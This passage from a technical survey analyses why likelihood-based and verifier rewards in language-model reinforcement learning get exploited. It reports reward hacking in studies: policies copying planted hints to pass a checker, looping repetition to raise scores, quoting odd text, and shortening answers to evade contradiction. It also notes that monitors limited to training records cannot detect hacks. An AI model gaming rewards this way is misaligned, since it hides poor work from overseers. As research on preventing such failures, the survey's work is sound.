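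But this condition is very hard to meet. It has to hold at the highest scores, which the reference model's texts almost never reach, so a test would contain few such cases. It also has to hold for each prompt separately, whereas calibration tests usually pool prompts. Training must also preserve the mix of texts at each score level, as the ideal policy does, but real training may not. Even with perfect calibration, a likelihood reward would still have specification error.

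### The optimiser's curse

The scorer's errors can mislead even when they are common and symmetric. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 on average. With a thousand options, it will be about 3.2. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

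This is the optimiser's curse, also called the winner's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces it to work by Harrison and March in 1984 and by Smith and Winkler in 2006. Combining it with Goodhart's law gives what the paper calls Goodhart's curse, in which optimising a measure also tends to widen the gap between the measure and its target.

If the errors are pure noise, a fresh, independent estimate of the winning option will reveal that the first was too high. That remedy fails when the errors are systematic, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove with a simple example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. In one version, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily up to 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero. An analyst fits a straight line to unlimited data from random doses. On a scale where the best outcome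 is 1, the mean squared error is only about 0.003. But the line is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. Fitting the line again to separate data gives the same line, so it doesn't reveal the error.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignment and to evaluate it, estimated employment gains of around 60%. A frozen scorer has much the same role during training, because it is used both to train the policy and to measure its progress.

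### Heavy-tailed errors

The damage from errors depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the reward on the reference model's texts is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero.

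The construction gives a tiny probability to an enormous reward. Suppose the reference model exceeds a reward of 10,000 once in a hundred million texts. A policy that does so once in a thousand texts gains about 10 in average reward and diverges from the reference model by about 0.01 nats. The other 999 texts are unchanged, so if the extreme rewards are errors, the policy is hardly more useful than the reference model.

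The result is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, Kwa and colleagues prove that the ideal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, assuming that the true value has no upper limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find a similar dividing line for simple selection. They treat a measure as the goal plus an independent error, and examine how well the selected options meet the goal when someone keeps only those that score highest on the measure.

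| Goal | Error | Effect of increasingly strict selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation between measure and goal falls to zero, but extremely slowly |
| Bounded | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero, and the goal stops improving |
| Bounded | Power law | The correlation turns negative, and the goal falls back towards its average without selection |

The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. A worse option needs a larger error to pass a high threshold, and the larger the required error, the further the option tends to overshoot the threshold. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher on the measure.

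El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selection should be no stricter than the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

It is unclear how far these theorems apply to likelihood rewards. Plain probabilities and LongR's relative information gain can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. Undivided information gain can be as large as the passage's whole loss without the context, and that loss grows as the passage gets longer and more unusual. Even with a bounded reward, a weak penalty can let the policy concentrate on a small error, because an error of 0.3 at β = 0.025 has the same effect as an error of 3 at β = 0.25.

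Kwa and colleagues also examined the rewards from two older reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. If a policy had used the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its divergence would have increased by about 13 nats and its reward by less than 0.03, far too small a gain to justify the divergence.

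The assumption that a scorer's errors are independent of the text's quality is harder to accept. LeBrun and colleagues found that language models overestimate the probability of damaged sentences, which suggests that the errors can depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero at every level of the goal but have thicker tails for worse options. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

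### Distribution shift is only one cause

The best-known experiment on this subject is now several years old. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

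d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. After the experiments, they recalibrated the proxies by rescaling their scores. This didn't affect best-of-n because rescaling doesn't change the order of the responses.

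They attribute part of the shortfall to noise in the proxy, as in the optimiser's curse. But if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises. Such noise can't explain why the gold score fell. They expect the main reason was distribution shift, with the policy moving away from the text the proxy had learned from.

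*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a remedy based on this explanation, which is to retrain the reward model repeatedly during training, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is likely to generate. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

Shift does not fully explain exploitation, however, because a proxy can be wrong about text that the reference model already writes often. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs. One of them makes up half of the reference model's text and is worth 0, but the proxy gives it 0.9. Optimisation makes this output even more common, so quality declines from the start, even though the policy has not moved to unfamiliar text.

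Even the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw can occur with a handful of familiar outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three:

| Output | Reference probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is positively correlated with quality over the reference model's outputs, because C is rare and the proxy scores A above B. With these numbers, the exponential formula gives an average quality that rises from 0.74 to 0.86 as β falls to 0.04 and A replaces B. Average quality then drops to 0.55 at β = 0.005, as C replaces A, and approaches 0.4 as the penalty vanishes.

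### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

These calculations concern ideal policies and simple selection, but a neural network reaches its final policy through many small updates. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse those updates for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with a checker, which they call a verifier, that accepts or rejects each response. They assume that the checker never changes and accepts every correct response, but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

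Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The reward is p and the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the reward improves but correctness falls from 0.42 to 0.385. Moya and colleagues prove that an idealised, continuous form of training produces such a decline if and only if, at some moment,

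p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks displace correct responses among those accepted, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

They also work out when the share of hacks grows. For each group of responses, let g be the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters most increases the logarithm of that group's total probability. The share of hacks grows if and only if

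(g_hack − g_correct) · (g_correct − g_rejected) + q ‖g_hack − g_correct‖² > 0

The first term measures what they call leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also tend to favour hacks over correct ones. This can happen when a hack shares features with correct responses but is easier to learn. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks can reinforce themselves once they are common.

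In a simple simulated task, the outcome depended on the initial share of hacks. Acceptance and correctness improved when that share was 0.1. Correctness rose and then fell when it was 0.3, and fell throughout when it was 0.5.

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses, and then trained it with GRPO. On test prompts, the checker accepted 99.4% of the final model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

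The checker gives correct responses and hacks the same reward, so the ideal KL-regularised policy would keep them in their original proportions. If the model began with roughly equal numbers of each, about half of its accepted responses would still be correct after training. Instead, almost all of them were hacks. So even if a reward is right on average at each score level before training, the updates can change the mix of correct responses and hacks at that level.

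The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients in the training record would be the same if every accepted response were correct. Moya and colleagues conclude that no monitor limited to this record can detect whether hacks exist, and that no correction based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

Outside information does help. When every accepted response was audited for true correctness and the updates were adjusted to make the audited hacks less likely, correctness on test prompts reached 97.2%. With a quarter of the accepted responses audited, it reached 95.2%.

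The experiment made hacking easy by planting a hint and training the model to copy it. The theory assumes a yes-or-no reward, while likelihood rewards are graded. But a likelihood scorer can also give similar scores to a useful text and a useless one, and training may then favour whichever is easier to learn.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits the damage, and Wahi gives a bound for the case where the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M. The average gap between proxy and true reward can then change by at most

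M × √(KL/2)

In the example with 10,000 passages, M is 3 nats. At β = 1, the KL divergence is about 0.004, so the bound is 0.14 nats, and the actual change is less than 0.01. At β = 0.25, the divergence is about 8.5 and the bound is 6.2 nats, which is uninformative because no error exceeds 3. The guarantee is useful only when the policy changes very little, so it doesn't help with long-reasoning training like DAPO's.

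In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Stopping training early works if one knows when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in small artificial environments and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. In their explanation, the possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a face. Training then has to continue along the face, in a new direction that may lower the true reward.

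Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a stopping point that provably avoids any fall in the true reward, given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. But the method is cautious and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The limit describes how wrong the proxy can be, and for a likelihood reward, someone would have to find that limit by other means.

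### Finer calibration

Another approach, called multicalibration, is to require calibration within many overlapping subgroups of cases. A scorer might have to be calibrated on short texts, on texts with numbers, and on short texts with numbers. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* shows that multicalibration over a rich enough family of subgroups makes predictions optimal even when the distribution of inputs changes, as long as the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

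The right subgroups are hard to find because they have to include whatever kinds of text the policy might exploit, and each needs enough examples to measure its calibration. In the example with 10,000 passages, the relevant subgroup has one member, which is too few.

Ordinary calibration may be good enough in practice, at least for a while. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated a judge model on 1,024 labelled responses, froze it, and used its probability that an answer was correct as the reward. After 100 training steps, their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on 500 maths problems, compared with 76.9% when trained on the true answers. They saw no sign of reward hacking. The judge's expected calibration error on the policy's own responses was 0.074. When they read the probabilities from an ordinary output layer on the same underlying model, which is closer to how a likelihood reward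 works, the calibration error was 0.141.

This is encouraging, but the judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy, and training was short. Calibration also broke down when training used only problems that the policy usually failed. In that case, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were correct 17% of the time.

### Errors that do little harm

Many scoring errors have little effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that an output generally doesn't gain probability if its proxy reward is below the policy's initial average. An error that leaves a bad text below that average is therefore usually harmless. They also prove that errors that occur only on sufficiently improbable outputs have a negligible effect within a limited training time, because an output's influence on each update is proportional to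 its probability.

The 94% figure in the example with 10,000 passages describes the ideal policy, which training may never reach. If the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, the chance that the faulty passage is among them is about 0.08%, so an error on a single passage will probably go unnoticed.

If a response does contain the passage, GRPO can exaggerate the error. Suppose the error makes one of eight responses score higher than the other seven, which are tied. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that response an advantage of about 2.65, whether the error is 3 nats or 0.03. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out this division so that differences in their calibrated reward kept their original size.

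An error that doesn't change the ranking of the sampled responses usually does little harm, since the best response still gets the largest advantage, but it can slow learning. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre output that is initially much more probable than the best one. Giving the mediocre output too low a reward can then speed up training. In an experiment, they asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. The policy sometimes learned only the easier constraint when they rewarded each one separately, but it could learn both when they rewarded only full success. LongR could have a similar problem, since it gives a moderate reward to commonplace quotes that are easier to find than the right evidence.

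Ranking accuracy on a fixed test set therefore poorly predicts how well a reward will train a policy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4, even with versions of ranking accuracy that ignored some harmless errors.

Errors that many texts share are the most likely to matter. A scorer that overrates one odd passage poses little risk, but one that overrates a repeated phrase or an unusual format makes the same mistake across many prompts, and each sample containing that phrase or format gives the policy another chance to learn it. Wahi notes that such a class of errors can be too rare to affect a calibration score much and still dominate the text that an optimised policy writes.

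## Text that raises the score by being very predictable or very unusual

Repetition raises a language model's score on almost any prompt, because each copy of a sentence makes the next copy more probable. When the scorer evaluates the policy's own text, the policy can therefore earn more reward by repeating itself. A reward for information gain can instead encourage text so odd that no model could predict it without the document.

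### Why repetition becomes more and more probable

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to a hundred times in a row and recorded the probability of every token. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. With further copies, the average probability rose almost without interruption until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random tokens, although the probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

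Later work found the same pattern. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating a sentence ten times made it much more probable under every model tested, including a family ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes how token probabilities quickly approach 1 once a repetition loop has formed.

Repeating part of a text can greatly improve its score. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) scored 2,786 Wikipedia passages with a version of GPT-2. Adding one more copy of each passage's last ten tokens cut the average perplexity from 412 to 36. Adding twelve copies cut it to 4.8, and no passage scored worse than before. The direction of the effect is clear, although a few extreme passages inflate the starting average and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway.

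*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) compares two common explanations for why language models favor repetition. One is that the training text contains repetition, and the model learns it. The other is that the trained network contains copying circuits, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever came next. The two are compatible, since repetition in the training text affects whether such circuits form.

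For a likelihood reward, it matters more whether the high probabilities are wrong. People very rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so the jump in probability at the second copy could be partly an estimation error. But after several copies, a high probability for the next one is a sensible inference. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, demonstrated this with small models that learned to find paths through graphs. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the models behaved almost normally at the start of a path, but once they had begun to loop, the probability of continuing the loop rose towards 1. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

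Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that after a certain sentence, one text in a million repeats it for ever. In all other texts, the chance that the sentence immediately appears again is one in a thousand each time. The true probabilities are then:

| Copies so far | Probability that another copy follows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.999 |

After three copies, the text is as likely to repeat endlessly as to be ordinary. After four, it will almost certainly repeat endlessly, so even an exact scorer would give the fifth copy a probability close to 1.

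If an answer repeats a 20-token sentence a hundred times, and the first copy has a loss of 3.0 nats per token, that copy has a total loss of 60 nats. The next three copies together add about 14 nats, and the rest add almost nothing. The average loss over all hundred copies is 0.04 nats per token, far below that of any normal answer.

Repeating text in a loop raises the reward only because the reward divides the total log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Each extra token can only lower the total, so a reward based on the total favours short texts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes both outcomes in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on measures of its own confidence. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very brief answers, while rewarding low average entropy, meaning low uncertainty about each next token, led to repetition. The paper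 suggests that using average log-probability would probably reduce the bias towards short answers, which is likely true, but it can also cause repetition.

### Rewarding likelihood directly

Yoon and colleagues ran into that problem when they first added a likelihood term to their reward for satisfying constraints. A response that satisfied at least one constraint received a bonus of

0.1 × exp(average log-likelihood of the response given the request alone)

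which is a tenth of the geometric mean token probability. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with this bonus and compared it with the untrained model and with training on the checker alone.

| | Before training | Checker only | Checker plus likelihood bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | 22.22 | 41.44 | 36.78 |
| Response quality (1–10) | 3.98 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
| Average log-likelihood | −1.50 | −5.91 | −0.68 |
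| Length in tokens | 485 | 152 | 1,677 |

The bonus affected the likelihood as intended, but quality was even lower than with the checker alone. The responses had become long and repetitive. The share of two-token sequences in a response that were unique fell from 71.3% before training to 17.7% afterwards. The length limit was 2,048 tokens, and many responses probably reached it.

The bonus had a large effect even though it was small. A rise in log-likelihood from −1.50 to −0.68 adds only about 0.03 to the reward, whereas satisfying every constraint adds 1. But when all the responses in a group satisfy their constraints equally well, their rewards differ only in the bonus. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so a tiny difference produces as large an advantage as a big one would.

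A more accurate scorer would not have helped. The scorer here was a frozen copy of the policy from before training, not a smaller stand-in, so its probabilities are by definition the true ones for text that the starting policy writes. If the goal is text that this policy would probably have written, there is no estimation error, and the whole failure is specification error.

One could object that the starting policy is itself a flawed model of good answers. Pipis and colleagues provide some support for this. When always picking the most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to competition maths problems, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had been trained to imitate. A perfect imitator would not loop more than its teacher, so errors in learning must contribute. A better model of human answers might therefore overrate loops less.

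Even a perfect model of human answers can give its highest probabilities to bad texts, as Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet*. In their example, a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, but one time in a trillion the training data contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and each bad text has a probability of 10⁻¹³. A perfectly trained model would almost never write a bad text, even though each one is far more probable than any single good abstract.

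Reinforcement learning can turn this curiosity into a practical problem. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each text's original probability by exp(s/β). If the score s is the text's log-likelihood under the original policy π₀, the result is

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, training squares every probability before rescaling. In the example, this raises the ten bad texts' share of the probability from one trillionth to more than 99.999%. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens weakens this effect, but among texts of equal length it still favours the same ones. Yoshida and colleagues make a similar point about translation, where a bad output that copies the input has an ordinary length, so dividing by length doesn't help exclude it.

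They also searched for the single most probable response of several real models. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model, this response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts and often repeated the prompt otherwise. For versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts. The argument does not depend on the weaknesses of these old models.

### Keeping likelihood within a band

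Yoon and colleagues settled on a remedy called CALIF, which stops rewarding likelihood beyond a certain point. Before training, the starting policy writes two responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The scorer computes the average log-likelihood of each response given the request alone. The constrained response's score sets the lower edge of a band, and the unconstrained response's score sets the upper edge.

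Suppose the edges of the band are −2.0 and −1.2, and a response satisfies all its constraints. If its value is −2.5, it receives the checker's reward of 1. At −1.5 it is inside the band and receives 1.1. At −0.7 it is above the band and receives 0. If the two edges come out in the wrong order, no response receives a bonus, but any response with a value above the unconstrained response's still receives 0.

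A response less likely than the lower edge may not properly address the request. The policy had no constraints to work around when it wrote the response that set the upper edge, so a response more likely than that may have an inflated score. This assumes that the starting policy already answers plain requests well.

With CALIF, Qwen3-1.7B maintained its quality, scoring 4.01, and 69.8% of its two-token sequences were unique. Removing either edge of the likelihood band lowered quality. Without the lower edge, responses shrank to 106 tokens and quality fell to 2.16. Without the upper edge, the bonus no longer grew with likelihood inside or above the band, but likelihood still drifted upwards and quality fell to 3.51. The exact position of the edges seems to matter less, since narrower and wider bands based on eight responses of each kind gave quality scores of 4.04 and 4.00.

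Across the five model configurations, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points, less than half the 17.95-point gain from the checker alone. Much of the checker's extra gain was presumably of little value, since the checker-only policies' average quality fell sharply while CALIF's rose slightly, to 4.59. A stronger KL penalty worked less well than CALIF. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty fifty times the usual one also restored quality to 3.98, but satisfaction reached only 23.00, compared with 28.78 for CALIF.

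CALIF takes less compute because it needs no judge model, but training with a judge can produce higher quality. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood test with grades from a 30-billion-parameter model, quality rose from 5.23 to 5.43 for one policy and from 4.95 to 5.32 for another. This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because training and the final evaluation used the same grading instructions. CALIF did better on most of the other measures.

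The band also has weaknesses that were not observed in these experiments. An unusually clear answer could be more predictable than the one sampled response that sets the upper edge, in which case it would receive no reward. A policy could also reach the band by combining very predictable text with very unusual text. For example, if half of a response is a loop with a log-likelihood of −0.1 per token and the other half is gibberish at −2.9, the average is −1.5. The share of unique sequences suggests that CALIF's policy did not do this, though longer training might give it more opportunity.

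CALIF fixed the repetition without changing the scorer, which is good evidence that the problem was in how the reward used the probabilities.

### Rewarding text that is hard to predict

Scoring by information gain removes the advantage of repetition. If a quote contains the same text four times and the last three copies add no loss, its average loss falls to a quarter, both with and without the document. The relative gain stays the same, and the absolute gain (the difference between the two losses) falls to a quarter.

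But the undivided, or absolute, gain can never exceed the quote's loss without the document, so only text that is very hard to predict can receive the largest rewards. LongR addresses this problem by dividing the gain by that loss. In each made-up example below, the document removes 90% of the loss.

| Quote | Loss alone | Loss with query and document | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
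| An odd string of symbols | 8.0 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.90 |
| A specific detail, such as an ID code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| A plain sentence that answers the question | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.90 |

Under the absolute reward, the odd string gets four times the reward of the plain sentence, which can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. With LongR's other rewards unchanged, a well-formatted wrong answer that quotes the string gets 1 + 7.2 = 8.2, while a well-formatted correct answer that quotes the plain sentence gets 1 + 2 + 1.8 = 4.8. Under the relative reward, the totals are 1.9 and 3.9, so the correct answer scores higher.

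Dividing removes the preference for odd text only if a text's loss with the document is proportional to its loss without it. But copied text may have about the same loss whatever it says. If all three quotes had a loss of 0.4 with the document, their relative gains would be 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The odd string would still score highest, although its lead would be small compared with the 2.0 for a correct answer.

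Yu and colleagues compared the two rewards in training. They also tried a threshold version that gives a quote 1 if its relative gain exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The table shows overall scores on LongBench v2.

| Contextual reward | 8B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.80 | 30.42 |
| Absolute gain | 32.41 | 31.61 |
| Threshold | 34.10 | 33.95 |
| Relative gain | 36.23 | 35.44 |

The relative reward beat the absolute one by about 3.8 points at both policy sizes. This looks like a real difference, since re-running one trained policy with three decoding seeds gave a standard deviation of about 1 point, though that doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ. The absolute reward made little difference, at −0.4 points for the larger policy and +1.2 for the smaller one. The larger policy's loss was concentrated in documents of more than 128,000 tokens, where it scored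 25.00 with the absolute reward, 32.41 without any contextual reward and 39.12 with the relative one. On medium-length documents, it scored slightly higher with the absolute reward than with the relative one.

Yu and colleagues attribute the poor result to reward hacking, writing that the policy tends to produce "unnecessarily verbose or esoteric segments" to raise the loss without context. This is plausible, but they give no examples, lengths or losses of quotes from the run with the absolute reward. They checked for padding and irrelevant quotation only in the policy trained with the relative reward.

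The formula supports their account of esoteric text, which can gain more reward, better than their account of verbose text. Verbose text has no obvious advantage because the reward averages over tokens within a quote and then over quotes.

The benchmark scores may also have a simpler explanation. Absolute gains of several nats could far outweigh the 2.0 reward for a correct answer, so the policy would learn less about answering even if its quotes were sensible. Tracking the quotes' loss without context during training would help separate the explanations, because that loss should have risen if the policy was learning to quote odd text. Another test would be to scale the absolute gain down to the same average size as the relative gain. If scale was the whole problem, the gap in benchmark scores should close.

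If the policy did seek out odd text, an exact scorer would not have prevented it. An unusual string really is improbable on its own and predictable given the document, so the gain of 7.2 nats may be accurate. Exact probabilities would only change which odd texts score highest. LeBrun and colleagues found that models underestimate the probability of rare but normal sentences and overestimate that of garbled ones. Correcting both errors in the probabilities computed without the document would reduce the gain from quoting a rare sentence and increase the gain from quoting garbled text, such as a badly scanned table.

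### When the scorer gives almost no signal

A scorer can also fail without anyone exploiting it, by giving nearly every output the same score. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical texts and answer health questions. A checker split each answer into claims and labelled each one as supported by the retrieved evidence, contradicted by it or neutral. The reward was

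base reward × (1 + φ) + format penalty

where the base reward depends on agreement with a reference answer and on length, and φ averages the labels. Supported claims raise φ, contradicted claims lower it, and neutral claims add nothing.

One version of the checker chose its labels using log-probabilities from Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model. It labelled 97–99% of claims neutral, so φ was close to zero for almost every answer and the checker barely affected training. Ji and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the gradient to zero, but that applies only to the checker's contribution. The policy still learned from the base reward, which continued to vary. On a standard measure of similarity to physicians' answers, the policy's answers scored 0.599, compared with 0.600 for the best other version.

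The claims themselves were mostly sound. GPT-4o-mini, which Ji and colleagues used as a separate judge, found 80.1% of them supported. They traced the collapse to three causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Change, added to those above it | Claims labelled supported |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Show the checker 768 tokens of evidence instead of 256 | 35.7% |
| Let GPT-4o-mini split the answer into single claims | 37.5% |
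| Let GPT-4o-mini choose the labels as well | 65.6–77.5% |

A scorer with exact probabilities would have fixed only part of this. If the supporting passage has been cut off, "neutral" is the correct label for the remaining text, and exact probabilities would favour it too. The same is true when a sentence combines a supported claim with an unsupported one. Only the last step in the table points to errors in Meditron's probabilities, and the evidence there is mixed. Elsewhere, Ji and colleagues report 75.8% for a checker that also combined GPT-4o-mini's claim splitting with Meditron's log-probabilities, although it judged a different policy's answers. Each figure comes from a single training run.

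The three-way label probably made the problem worse. If the probability of "neutral" is 0.98 for one claim and 0.60 for another, neither claim contributes to φ. A reward that used the probability of "supported" directly would preserve the difference, but under GRPO it could also magnify differences that are only noise.

A small classifier trained on labelled pairs of clinical sentences did not collapse, and classified 54.0% of claims as supported. Using GPT-4o-mini as the checker during training gave a stronger signal, but the policy soon exploited it by writing shorter answers, which made fewer claims that the evidence could contradict. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130.

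## Reasoning and memory that give the answer away

When the scorer evaluates a fixed reference answer, the policy gains nothing by making its own text predictable. But the policy can still make the answer probable by writing it down first, as with the note "391" in the earlier multiplication example.

### Three ways to score the reference answer

Let x be the question, z the policy's reasoning and a the reference answer, which has n tokens. Let p₁ be the scorer's probability for the first token of a given x and z, p₂ its probability for the second token given x, z and the first, and so on. Three common rewards are:

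| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| VeriFree | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, the probability of the whole answer |
| RLPR | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n, minus the same average without z, with negative results set to 0 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₙ, sometimes divided by n |

VeriFree is the method of *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, whose reward, as mentioned earlier, equals the policy's expected success at matching the reference answer exactly. If π is the policy and a′ an answer it might sample, that expected success is

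Σ π(a′ | x, z) × [1 if a′ = a, otherwise 0] = π(a | x, z)

because every term of the sum but one is zero. The equality holds on two conditions. One is that only a single string counts as correct. If the reference answer is 8/5 and the policy is about to write 1.6, its reward will be low although its answer is right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such rewards, conclude that VeriFree trades the wrongly accepted answers of judge models for the wrongly rejected ones of exact matching.

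The other condition is that the policy is its own scorer, since the success rate is measured on the policy's own samples. With a separate scorer, the reward is the success rate the scorer would have if it wrote the answer itself, given the policy's reasoning.

A weak scorer gives a higher reward to reasoning that states the answer outright. Suppose the question is how many pens there are in seven boxes of 12 plus 5 loose ones, and the reasoning is "7 × 12 = 84, and 5 more." The policy might then write 89 with probability 0.98, while a small scorer that is worse at arithmetic gives 89 a probability of only 0.60. If the reasoning ends with "that makes 89", both probabilities are 0.98. Adding those words raises the small scorer's reward from 0.60 to 0.98 without making the policy any more likely to answer correctly.

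A separate scorer also removes part of the training. When the policy scores itself, the gradient of the expected VeriFree reward is the average over sampled reasoning of

π(a | x, z) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, z)]

The first term in the brackets makes useful reasoning more likely. The second makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, as ordinary supervised training would. A frozen scorer's reward provides only the first term, so something else, such as an outcome reward, has to train the policy to answer.

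The second, supervised term can also teach the policy to give correct answers after wrong reasoning. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* gives the example of reasoning that arrives at 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. A log-probability reward gives the supervised term a weight of 1 however bad the reasoning is, so the policy learns to answer 6 after an argument for 7. VeriFree multiplies that term by the probability the policy gives to 6 after that reasoning, which is small here. The paper suggests this as one reason log-probability methods did worse in earlier work. The difference may not matter much for accuracy, though. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems and always took its most probable answer, it got 43.3% right with log-probability rewards and 44.2% with VeriFree's.

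### A guess can earn as much as a derivation

Answer leakage is text that makes the reference answer likely by stating or hinting at it, without supporting it. Here are some made-up probabilities from a small scorer for the question about pens:

| Reasoning | Probability of 89 | Information gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0 |
| "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 + 5 = 89." | 0.98 | 2.98 |
| "It's probably 89." | 0.98 | 2.98 |
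| "7 × 12 = 84, and 5 more." | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| "It's probably 87." | 0.01 | −1.61 |

The lucky guess gets as much reward as the full derivation, and more than sound working that stops one step short of the answer. This is a specification error, because exact probabilities would hardly change the rewards. People who write "It's probably 89" nearly always go on to answer 89.

An outcome reward also gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct derivation, but the three likelihood rewards differ in the average reward they give for guessing. On a yes-or-no question where the policy can do no better than chance, it can write reasoning that leaves the likelihood of the correct answer at 0.5, or commit to a guess that moves it to 0.98 or 0.02 with equal probability.

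| Reward | Without a guess | Average with a guess |
|---|---|---|
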